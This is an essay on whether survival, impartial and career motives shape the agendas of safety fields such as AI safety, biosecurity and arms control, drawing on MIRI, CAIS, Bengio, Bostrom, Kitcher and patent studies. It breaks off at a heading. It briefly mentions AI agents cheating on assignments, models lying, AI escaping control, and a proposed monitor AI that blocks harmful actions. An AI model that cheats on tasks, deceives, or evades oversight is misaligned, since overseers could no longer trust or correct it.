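# Whether the motives that draw people into a safety field shape its technical agenda

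## What does it mean for motives to shape a technical agenda?

People study catastrophic dangers for different reasons. Some fear for their own lives and their families' lives, some want to do as much good as they can for everyone, and some want an interesting job with good prospects. These motives may or may not affect which problems people study, which dangers they treat as the main threat and which methods they use. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews many studies, dispersed across several disciplines, of how scientists choose topics. Few studies have directly tested whether motives shape research in fields that deal with catastrophe.

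Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks fear the same danger but work on different problems. Both lead organisations dedicated to preventing AI from wiping out humanity, according to Matteo Wong's 2025 article in The Atlantic, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. Soares told Wong that "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already changed course. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and communications ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety, which mostly builds tests and technical safety methods. In September 2026 it released CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents cheat on assignments when honest work is difficult.

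A difference in belief explains the contrast between the two men at least as well as a difference in what they want. MIRI thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. A centre that keeps publishing safety methods presumably has more hope for them.

### Agendas, threat models and motives

A technical agenda is the set of problems a field works on, along with its methods and standards of success. In a 2021 example from the Center for AI Safety's research list, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, Hendrycks and three co-authors named four problems for machine learning safety: withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering AI systems, and reducing hazards in their deployment. A threat model is an account of what could go wrong, through whom or what, by which steps and with what harm. Hendrycks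 and two colleagues published a set of threat models in 2023, covering malicious use, races between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on next.

The survival motive is the wish to keep oneself and one's family alive. The impartial motive is the wish to do the most good, counting everyone equally. It often leads to longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should be a main concern when deciding what to do now, but a person can weigh all living people equally and still think little about the far future. The career motive is the wish for income, position, reputation or interesting work.

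These categories only partly match what researchers report. *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice* (Nelson, 2024) surveyed 409 researchers who had published in public administration and public policy journals, and found three motives behind their choice of projects: personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest. The career motive as defined here includes both personal gain and intellectual interest. The survey has little bearing on the survival motive, because few scholars of public administration see their subject as a threat to their lives.

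### The four fields

Nuclear arms control guards against nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. It began in 1945 among physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb, and by the early 1960s it had become a profession with its own institutes and journals. Physicists, military strategists, diplomats and lawyers work in it.

Biosecurity guards against outbreaks that people cause, on purpose or through carelessness with dangerous organisms. In 1972 states agreed to outlaw biological weapons, but the civilian field took shape mainly in the 1990s and grew quickly after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Its members are microbiologists, physicians, public health officials and security analysts.

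Environmental science guards against damage to ecosystems, the climate and human health. Universities and governments built it from ecology, chemistry and the earth sciences in the 1960s and 1970s. It is far larger than the other three fields, and much of its work concerns harms that are far from catastrophic.

AI safety aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. MIRI turned to the problem around 2003, but machine-learning researchers did not join in large numbers until the following decade. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the part of the field most worried about catastrophe as a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts. People disagree about where AI safety ends and AI ethics begins.

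### Four routes from motive to agenda

Motives can affect a field before anyone in it chooses a problem, because they affect who enters and who stays. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern AI, said he had read books on AI safety but didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who "might not have a life in 10, 20 years". People who join a field out of worry for their families will probably differ from those who join for the salary. Newcomers bring their skills, so the agenda can move even if nobody thinks about motives when picking the next project.

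Motives can also affect problem choice directly, provided researchers are free to choose. Turner and Chubin (2020) describe a "liberal theory of science" in which only scientists are qualified and empowered to choose their problems. The chemists Michael Polanyi and James Bryant Conant modelled it on the physical chemistry of the 1930s. A scientist with such freedom and a strong career motive has reason to choose safe problems. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) sorted scientists' choices of which chemical relationships to study into five strategies. The rarer strategies tended to produce more important findings, but the ordinary reward of citations did not make up for the risk of failure. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years has less use for a steady publication record and might take more risks, though this is conjecture.

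The threat model is open to the same influence, since people with different motives have reason to count different harms. The research organisation Forethought, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, treats the value of the future as a product:

value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

The essay holds that more is at stake in the second factor. Someone motivated only by survival has reason to work on the first factor, while an impartial person may work on either. An impartial person may also work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far), even if the suffering would begin long after everyone now alive has died. A more unusual example is a 2026 study on the Center for AI Safety's list, which measured what AI models treat as good or bad for themselves and tried to improve their "functional wellbeing", a project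 that fear for one's own life would be unlikely to motivate.

Motive may also affect what counts as a solution. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might satisfy someone who wants only to avoid being killed by it. MIRI seeks a halt too, but it says that never developing artificial superintelligence would be an "enormous tragedy", so it sees the halt as a way to gain time and would not be satisfied with a permanent ban.

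Standards of success also matter in single experiments. The MASK benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, separates a model's honesty from the accuracy of its beliefs, because many earlier tests of honesty had measured accuracy instead. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Researchers who kept using the older tests would have recorded progress in honesty where MASK showed none. People who need good results for their careers have some reason to prefer tests on which results improve, but the benchmark's findings do not show that anyone chose the older tests for that reason.

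### Rival explanations

Funding, employers, training, tools and the facts about the danger could each produce the same agenda whatever people's motives were.

Money limits even a founder with a strong sense of purpose. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025, and told Axios that $30 million should pay for about 18 months of basic research (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some group wants but nobody with resources carries out. Where there is a lot of undone science, researchers' wishes are a poor guide to the agenda.

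Employers set rules that staff must follow regardless of why they took the job. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, does not pursue research that makes AI safer only by making it generally more capable.

Researchers' training makes some topics easier to move into than others. Gautheron (2023) used physicists' moves between topics to infer what made some shifts harder than others, and found that the effort of learning a new area shaped where they went. Chance plays a large part earlier, when students enter a specialty. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a post by a former researcher who now interviews scientists as a journalist, describes students who find mentors in messy and arbitrary ways and then apply for whatever posts they qualify for, with interest in the specific topic "at best a distant third".

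Hendrycks's publications suggest how much a technical agenda depends on the tools and systems available. The early papers, from 2016 to 2019, test how neural networks handle corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. By 2024 Hendrycks was helping to build HarmBench, a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests, and by 2026 the subject was cheating by AI agents. Each kind of system had to exist before anyone could test it, so a change of motive isn't needed to explain the change in topics.

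MIRI's history shows that a change of belief can alter an organisation's agenda even when its aim stays the same. By its own account, the institute has always wanted the long-term future to go well. At its founding in 2000 it tried to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, took up theoretical work in 2013, and moved to an engineering-heavy programme in 2017, which Soares judged in 2020 to have "largely failed". It turned to policy in 2023, after GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and the public had proved more receptive to warnings about extinction. A constant aim cannot by itself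 explain these changes, especially since the first agenda was close to the opposite of the later ones. People who shared the aim also disagreed about the agenda. One colleague recorded a dissent in the same document, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength. This account is MIRI's own, and the motives of individual members may have varied more than the official mission.

Bengio's case supports the same conclusion. He says love of his children brought him into the field, but his choice of problem rests on a factual argument. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has both the ability and the intention to do harm. Ability will probably keep growing, so Bengio works on intention. He proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would block another AI system's proposed action if it estimated that the action was likely to cause harm. A parent who loved their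 children just as much but thought governments could stop the growth in ability might join MIRI's campaign for a halt.

Motives can affect which work individuals choose without changing what the field as a whole works on. Suppose a funder pays for ten posts in evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and ten in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Applicants may choose between them according to their motives, but the field will still have ten of each. Motives shape the agenda in the full sense only if people with different motives would have produced a different mix of work.

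### Why motives are hard to observe

Most people have several motives at once. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that what moved him was "not fear for myself but love", first of his own children and then of all children. Love of his own children falls under the survival motive, and love of all children comes close to the impartial one. In the talk, he also mentions the speed of progress that ChatGPT revealed, so a reader cannot tell how much love and this news each contributed to the change.

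Motives also change, and people do not always know their own. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's view that competition pushes AI companies to see their work as inherently beneficial. Bengio called this "motivated cognition", in which people shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had seen his own earlier research the same way. If so, his answers to a survey about his motives ten years earlier would have been sincere but misleading.

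The sociologist C. Wright Mills raised a deeper difficulty in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), where he rejected the idea that a stated motive is the outward sign of something inside the person. He treated motives as what people claim for themselves and attribute to others, in terms that particular social situations make acceptable. Murphy (2004), in *Anticipatory Accounts*, credits Mills with cutting the commonsense link between the reasons people give for an action and their state of mind before it. Later sociologists used the idea widely. *The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* (2024) reviews research on how people use stated motives to ward off stigma and advance their goals.

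In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander was unusually open about fitting arguments to audiences. He wrote that philosophers who are really moved by longtermism should say so. For other audiences he preferred to talk about existential risk, because "you and everyone you know might die" is a compelling problem that requires no controversial philosophy. This is a sensible and honest way to persuade people, but it means a count of survival and longtermist reasons in the field's public writing would partly reflect who the writing was for, not just what motivated the writers. The same caution applies to grant applications, job interviews and memoirs.

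### Correlation and cause

Even perfect knowledge of people's motives would not show whether those motives influenced what they work on. Suppose a survey finds that people with a survival motive work mostly on one problem and people with a career motive on another. Their motives may have led them to those problems, but the work may equally have produced the motives, since a person who spends years on extinction scenarios may come to fear extinction. Or something else may have produced both, such as a teacher who passed on a worry and a research method.

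A selection effect, meaning a pattern that arises from who enters or stays in a group and not from what the group does to its members, could produce the same result. Suppose 200 people join a field, half with a survival motive and half with a career motive. Each half is randomly split into 50 people on problem A, which pays badly, and 50 on problem B, which pays well. Forty of the career-motivated people on problem A leave, while ten people leave each of the other three groups.

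| | Start on A | Start on B | Remain on A | Remain on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival motive | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Career motive | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A survey of those who remain would find half of the survival group on problem A and only a fifth of the career group, although nobody chose a problem because of a motive. Motives in this example affected who stayed, so better pay on problem A would be a more effective remedy than an appeal to conscience. Interviews with established scientists can also make differences in who stayed look like differences in what people chose, because the people available to interview are, as 4gravitons puts it, "by and large survivors".

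Historical evidence has a similar weakness. Understanding Society's *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) describes how the sociologist Robert Merton counted English scientific articles from 1665 to 1702 and found that the life sciences gained ground while the physical and formal sciences lost it. Merton attributed the shift to the values and interests of the period, but this is an inference, since counting articles can't show why people wrote them.

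### What would count as evidence

The strongest support for the thesis would come from studies that record people's motives before they choose a problem and then follow everyone, including those who leave. If earlier motives predicted which problems people chose, even among those with the same training, employer and funding, rival explanations could not easily account for it. It would also support the thesis if people's motives changed before their topics did, while money and beliefs about the danger stayed the same. For the field as a whole, the best evidence would be an influx of people with a new motive, followed by work that existing funders had not already planned to support.

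The thesis that motives shape the agenda would be weaker if people with different motives chose the same problems once they held similar posts, if agendas changed with grants, new tools and new findings while motives did not, or if researchers changed topic first and revised their stated reasons afterwards. Any test of the thesis needs to measure beliefs separately from motives, because two people with the same motive can disagree about how long humanity has or what governments will do, and that disagreement alone may lead them to choose different problems.

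## Which problems would each motive pick if it were followed consistently?

To test whether motives shape an agenda, one first needs to know which problems people with each motive ought to prefer. For the survival and impartial motives, a simple formula gives predictions:

value of a project = reduction in the probability of a disaster × harm avoided

The motive determines whose harm counts. People who care only about their own survival count one death, people who care equally about everyone alive count about 8 billion, and longtermists also count everyone who might be born later. The career motive has to be assessed differently, because income and reputation depend on what colleagues and employers reward. These predictions assume that people follow a single motive consistently, which real AI researchers may not do.

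### Three projects

Suppose a 30-year-old researcher can choose among three projects. Project A cuts the chance of human extinction in 10 years' time by 1 percentage point. Project B cuts by 3 points the chance of a disaster in 10 years' time that would kill half of humanity. Project C cuts the chance of extinction in 80 years' time by 2 points.

Project A lowers the researcher's own risk of death by 1 percentage point. Project B lowers it by 1.5 points, since the researcher would have an even chance of surviving the disaster. Project C barely lowers it, because the researcher would be 110 by then. The comparison with the wider counts assumes that half a billion of the people alive today will still be alive in 80 years, that humanity would recover fully from the disaster in B, and that a trillion more people will be born unless humanity goes extinct.

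| Project | Cut in the researcher's own risk of death | Expected deaths avoided among people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 point | 80 million | about 10 billion |
| B | 1.5 points | 120 million | 120 million |
| C | about 0 | 10 million | about 20 billion |

A researcher who cares only about staying alive prefers B, then A, then C. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive today, and who may be entirely unselfish, has the same order of preference. In this example, the order changes to C, A, B only when future people count, so the difference doesn't come from selfishness.

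Researchers with different motives have less reason to disagree about what to work on if they expect a catastrophe soon than if they expect it late in the century. If the danger in C were 10 years away instead of 80, the project would cut the researcher's own risk by 2 percentage points and save 160 million of the people alive today, so all three kinds of researcher would put C first.

Beliefs about recovery also matter. If the disaster in B had more than a one-in-three chance of leading to permanent collapse, a longtermist would prefer B to A. If the chance were more than two in three, they would also prefer B to C.

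The survival motive includes the wish to keep one's family alive, so it gives Project C a little more weight. A child who is 2 today would be 82 when the danger in C arrived. If the child has an even chance of living that long, C cuts the child's risk of dying in the catastrophe by 1 percentage point, as much as A does. But an 82-year-old has few years left to lose, so C would add only about a month to the child's expected life, while B would add about a year. A parent who also cares about unborn grandchildren is already giving weight to future people.

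Some impartial views reject the formula. Contractualism, roughly the view that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, compares people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that contractualism supports helping the global poor over funding work on existential risk. Someone in extreme poverty has a strong claim to help, whereas an existential-risk project may offer each person only a small reduction in risk.

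### The last one per cent

The contrast between Projects A and B resembles one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

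The formula shows why people with different motives would disagree. For someone who wants only to stay alive, going from peace to the first war raises the risk of death by 99 percentage points, and going from the first war to the second raises it by 1 more. For a longtermist, nearly all the loss comes from the deaths of the last 1% of people.

Whether the longtermist is right depends on whether an outcome can be bad if it is bad for nobody, since people who never exist can't suffer from their absence. Parfit (2017) rejected the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one, calling it "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. He thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what they could achieve over millions or billions of years.

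The choice of whom to count also affects policy arguments. McMahan (1986) criticised treating nuclear deterrence only as a question of whether it would be better to be "red or dead". This leaves out people in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

Most people seem closer to the view that Parfit rejected. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. A later study in the United States and China, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median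 answer was about 30%. The median estimate of the risk this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. If newcomers to a safety field resemble the general public, few of them will arrive with longtermist priorities.

### How often the motives disagree in practice

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely reach different practical conclusions. To show them disagreeing, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

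Alexander doubted that anyone faces such a choice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which effective charities could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in existential risk. If so, the work is worth funding even for people who give no weight to the far future.

Replies to the essay described cases where the two views lead to different work. Longtermists have more reason to build refuges and plan for the recovery of civilisation, because they consider a pandemic that kills everyone far worse than one that kills 99%. They also want to reduce existential risk permanently, while someone with a shorter horizon may be content to reduce it for one lifetime. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, longtermists might still work on AI after others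 had switched to other problems. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, replied that any agreement between the two groups was "very fragile" and could end as funding grew or evidence changed.

Shulman and Thornley make a more detailed case for agreement in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They combine published estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together imply a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

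The two philosophers then apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including better laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk and research on AI safety. They assume that these measures would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, with a high discount rate for future benefits, this is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction, which they judge plausible but have not measured.

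Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to want refuges, more spending overall, and a shift of money from nuclear war towards AI and pandemics, none of which this analysis would support on its own. The shift follows from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. On these estimates, nuclear war is half as likely a disaster as an AI catastrophe for someone who counts present lives, but a hundredth as likely for someone who counts only existential risk. Other things being equal, longtermists should therefore be rarer in nuclear arms control than in AI safety.

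According to Shulman and Thornley, a government that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist government, because the best measures are justified on both views and further spending yields much less. For example, suppose two measures against engineered pathogens would each halve a 1% existential risk. The first one adopted reduces the risk by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter of a point. This argument works better for governments than for individual researchers, because a government can fund every measure on the list, while a researcher usually has to choose one problem. Even a small difference in ranking can therefore determine what a researcher spends a career on.

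The two philosophers also reject a strict longtermist policy because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. *More Longtermism* (Ball, 2022) quotes an example from the journalist Matt Yglesias. Suppose climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would reduce it to 0.0001%. By the formula, the killing would save about 72,000 present lives in expectation and end 4 billion. The expected lives saved would exceed the lives lost only if the future held more than about 440 trillion people, and some longtermists expect more than that. Most people would refuse whatever the number, which suggests that hardly anyone follows the formula without limits.

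People may also move easily between the two groups. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, cited by Shulman and Thornley, 23% of participants judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. That rose to 50% when participants were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Researchers surveyed about their motives could therefore answer differently depending on what the survey mentioned first.

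### One person's risk and one person's influence

In July 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain who worked on AI safety calculated how likely he was to die young because of AI. He used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 50% chance of highly capable AI arriving by 2052. He took a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe, if such AI arrived, from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and his chance of dying from other causes from British mortality tables. Over 30 years he put his risk of death at 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from everything else. These figures imply a 41% chance that AI would be the cause if he died young (3.7 ÷ 9.0).

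The inputs date from 2022, and even then he thought they were too low. He guessed that there was a 25% chance of catastrophe and an even chance that the technology would arrive by 2040. The 41% figure is easy to misread, since by his own calculation he would probably not die young. One critic pointed out that looking only at early deaths makes buses seem more important than Alzheimer's disease. He replied, correctly, that an early death takes away more years of life, but the 3.7% figure describes his risk better than the 41% does.

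He did not think selfishness could justify his work, because one person has so little effect on the danger. If a whole career in AI safety cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, the researcher's own risk of death falls by the same amount, which is roughly the risk an average American runs on the roads in three days. The same career saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley make the general point that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few would benefit personally from working towards it.

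Selfishness therefore strongly affects whether someone should join a safety field, even if it hardly affects which project they should choose once they have joined. A consistent person who cared only about their own survival would leave the research to others and reduce everyday risks instead, for example by driving more carefully. Anyone who joins out of fear for their own life presumably has another motive as well or overestimates their influence. A few people with unusual power, such as the head of a leading AI company, might be right to think they have that much influence.

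### When the wish to survive favours speed

All three projects assume that a catastrophe is the main threat to the researcher's life. For most people, ageing and disease are bigger threats, so someone who wants to live as long as possible might prefer to study those. They might even want advanced AI sooner, hoping it would provide cures.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this argument for everyone alive today. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

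(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, waiting is often better, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. An early launch tends to be better if safety progress is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary. If the initial risk is extreme and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

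In a more detailed version, safety research moves fastest just after the first capable system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. Bostrom therefore often favours building that system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who accepted this would prepare tests for the pause and might see no harm in speeding up AI development before it, but someone who expected the first capable system to escape control would want most of the safety work done before it was built.

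How long a person should be willing to wait depends heavily on their age. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A 30-year-old with a 1% chance of dying in the meantime would see their chance of living to a safe launch rise from 80% to 89%. An 85-year-old with a two-in-three chance of dying first would see it fall from 80% to 30%. Bostrom concludes that people who are sick, poor or unhappy should also accept less delay, because they have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A longtermist would accept the ten-year delay, because it halves the risk and takes up a tiny part of the future.

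*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's earlier book, already notes that concern for existing people favours speed. MacAskill raised the conflict in 2022 in his reply to Alexander. He worried that people who came to AI safety without longtermism might decide that the benefits of AI to themselves outweighed the risk and try to accelerate AI.

Safety research could even backfire if people like that controlled AI. Suppose a selfish developer would launch at any risk of catastrophe below 97%, and the risk is now 98%. A safety technique that cuts the risk to 90% would persuade the developer to launch, raising the chance of an AI catastrophe from zero to 90%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes the general point that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

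Bostrom has since written that, all things considered, he would not endorse this way of counting, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. The wish to survive doesn't settle the matter either. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

### How the career motive spreads researchers out

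People who want recognition have reason to choose problems where they can win it, and their choice depends on how many others are competing. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. In the story, only model-building could have succeeded, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

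In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. If n people use a method that succeeds with probability p(n), each has this chance of winning:

p(n) ÷ n

A chemist switches methods whenever they would have a better chance after joining the other one. The neglected method becomes more attractive as more people use the favoured one.

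Suppose 10 researchers each choose one of two approaches to a problem. With n people working on it, the first approach succeeds with probability n/(n + 2), and the second with half that probability. A successful approach earns one unit of credit, split equally among the people working on it. If everyone takes the first approach, each can expect 0.083 units. One person who moves to the second can expect 0.167, so people begin to move. Once they are divided 7 and 3, those on the first approach can expect 0.111 each and would get only 0.083 by moving. Those on the second can expect 0.100 and would gain nothing by moving back. This division is therefore stable, as is 8 and 2, so credit-seekers settle near 7 and 3. People who each pick the likelier approach without regard to the others all choose the first.

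If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 83% when everyone takes the first and 84% when 7 people take the first and 3 take the second. The gain is small because the first approach is so good. If it turned out that the first approach could not work, as in Kitcher's story, the undivided group would have no chance of success, while the divided group would have a 30% chance.

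Researchers who wanted the problem solved, no matter by whom, would also spread out, as ambitious ones would, because each would go where one more person helped most. If nine people were already on the first approach, joining them would raise the overall chance of success by 1.5 points, while starting the second would raise it by 3. Ten such researchers would end up with eight on the first approach and two on the second, which gives the best possible chance of success, 85%. Kitcher calls researchers "altruistically rational" if they will pursue an approach they consider inferior when that serves the community's goals. In this example they would divide the work almost exactly as credit-seekers do, so an observer could not tell from the division alone which motive had produced it.

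Kitcher acknowledges that the model requires people to know roughly what each approach's chances are and how many others are pursuing it. He also acknowledges that an approach may need many people before it has any real prospect of success. Nobody then gains by switching to it alone, so ambitious researchers may crowd together after all. The head of a laboratory can solve this problem by moving a whole team at once.

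Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In his view, this "priority rule" allocates researchers among competing programmes. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (2016) describes the rule as drawing people towards projects that are likely to succeed and away from those with many rivals. Strevens finds that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first, as with finding the structure of a molecule. Safety work fits that condition less well. A second, independent safeguard may be valuable because the first could fail, yet its inventor would get much less credit.

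Checking earlier results has the same problem. Romero (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the priority rule discourages scientists from trying to replicate them. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines other ways the pursuit of credit can distribute researchers poorly.

Credit also rewards speed, which can push researchers back onto the same problems. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill, models scientists who must decide how long to let a project mature. More time improves the work but increases the risk that a rival will publish first. Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes another model of the priority rule, built by Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan. In their own account, *What institutional reforms will make science more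 efficient and reliable*, they ask whether fear of being beaten to publication leads scientists to do sloppy work. Some journals have acted on that worry by agreeing to publish findings identical to those a rival has just published.

Suppose, in the example of the 10 researchers, that the first approach gives publishable results in two years and the second takes six. If all 10 have three-year contracts, none of them can wait for the second, even if nobody else is working on it, so they all return to the first. With permanent posts, they would again split about 7 to 3. The career motive therefore leads researchers to neglected problems when they can wait for the credit, and to crowded ones when they need a publication before their next job application.

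## How much do personal stakes and money move scientists' choice of topic?

Kitcher's chemists lose nothing when they change methods, but real scientists have equipment, skills and a reputation in one subject, and they lose some of that when they leave it. Economists have estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to switch subjects, and how closely inventors' work follows their own lives. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and business, where it is fairly easy to tell whom an invention serves, and very little of it records motives directly.

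### Do inventors work on their own problems?

In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Koning explained in The Conversation that they ran the text of 441,504 patents through a US National Library of Medicine program that labels medical documents by subject. The labels show whether a patent concerns women's health, men's health or neither. They found that patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health, and that this difference appeared across decades and research areas.

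The 35% is a relative figure. If 10% of all-male teams' patents focused on women, 13.5% of all-female teams' patents would, and the great majority would still be about something else. In an earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) reported that the share of biomedical patents focused on women rose from about 9.5% to 13.5% over the period. Koning also estimated in The Conversation that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. That estimate assumes the additional women would have chosen topics much as the existing ones did.

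Authority seems to matter too. In the 2019 version, teams with at least one woman were 19% more likely to produce a patent focused on women, and teams led by a woman were 26% more likely. Koning and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect for leaders, because junior scientists usually join projects that someone else has chosen. They treated the first inventor listed on a patent as the leader, which is common practice but not always accurate.

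These inventors were not randomly assigned to teams, so the topic may determine who is on the team. For example, a company that already works on breast cancer may attract more women. Comparing inventions for the same disease reduces this problem, and Koning reports that even among inventions for atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, women were more likely to target women's specific needs. Differences between employers could still explain some of the gap.

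A personal stake can also come from someone else's illness. According to AFP, Koning started the project after a family member was diagnosed with postpartum preeclampsia, a condition marked by high blood pressure. A study that sorted researchers by gender would have missed his reason for choosing the topic.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023) linked company founders and patent inventors to data on who uses or buys their products. In each of their American samples, the products and industries of female inventors and founders had more female customers than those of their male counterparts.

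| Sample | Average share of use or sales going to women | Difference between female and male innovators |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of phone-app companies | 54% | 9.2 points |
| Founders of consumer-goods companies | 26% | 4.7 points |
| Patent inventors at consumer-goods companies | 27% | 2.7 points |
| Patent inventors, across industries | 57% | 2.2 points |

For consumer goods, "sales going to women" means sales to households headed by a woman. The gap is wider for founders than for their companies' inventors, and Einiö and colleagues suggest that founders set a company's direction while inventors carry it out. This fits the stronger effect for women who lead medical research teams. There are similar patterns for age and family income. A consumer-goods founder ten years older than another sells to customers about 1.4 years older on average, and entrepreneurs from rich families are more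 likely to work in industries that sell to rich households.

The match between inventors' and customers' gender across American industries stayed about the same from 1984 to 2014, although women's share of inventors rose from 5% to 13%. But Koning, Samila and Ferguson found that the match had weakened in the life sciences, and thought this might be because public funding for women's health had grown. If so, money can partly substitute for a personal stake by giving people without one a reason to work on the topic.

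### Evidence from Finnish classmates

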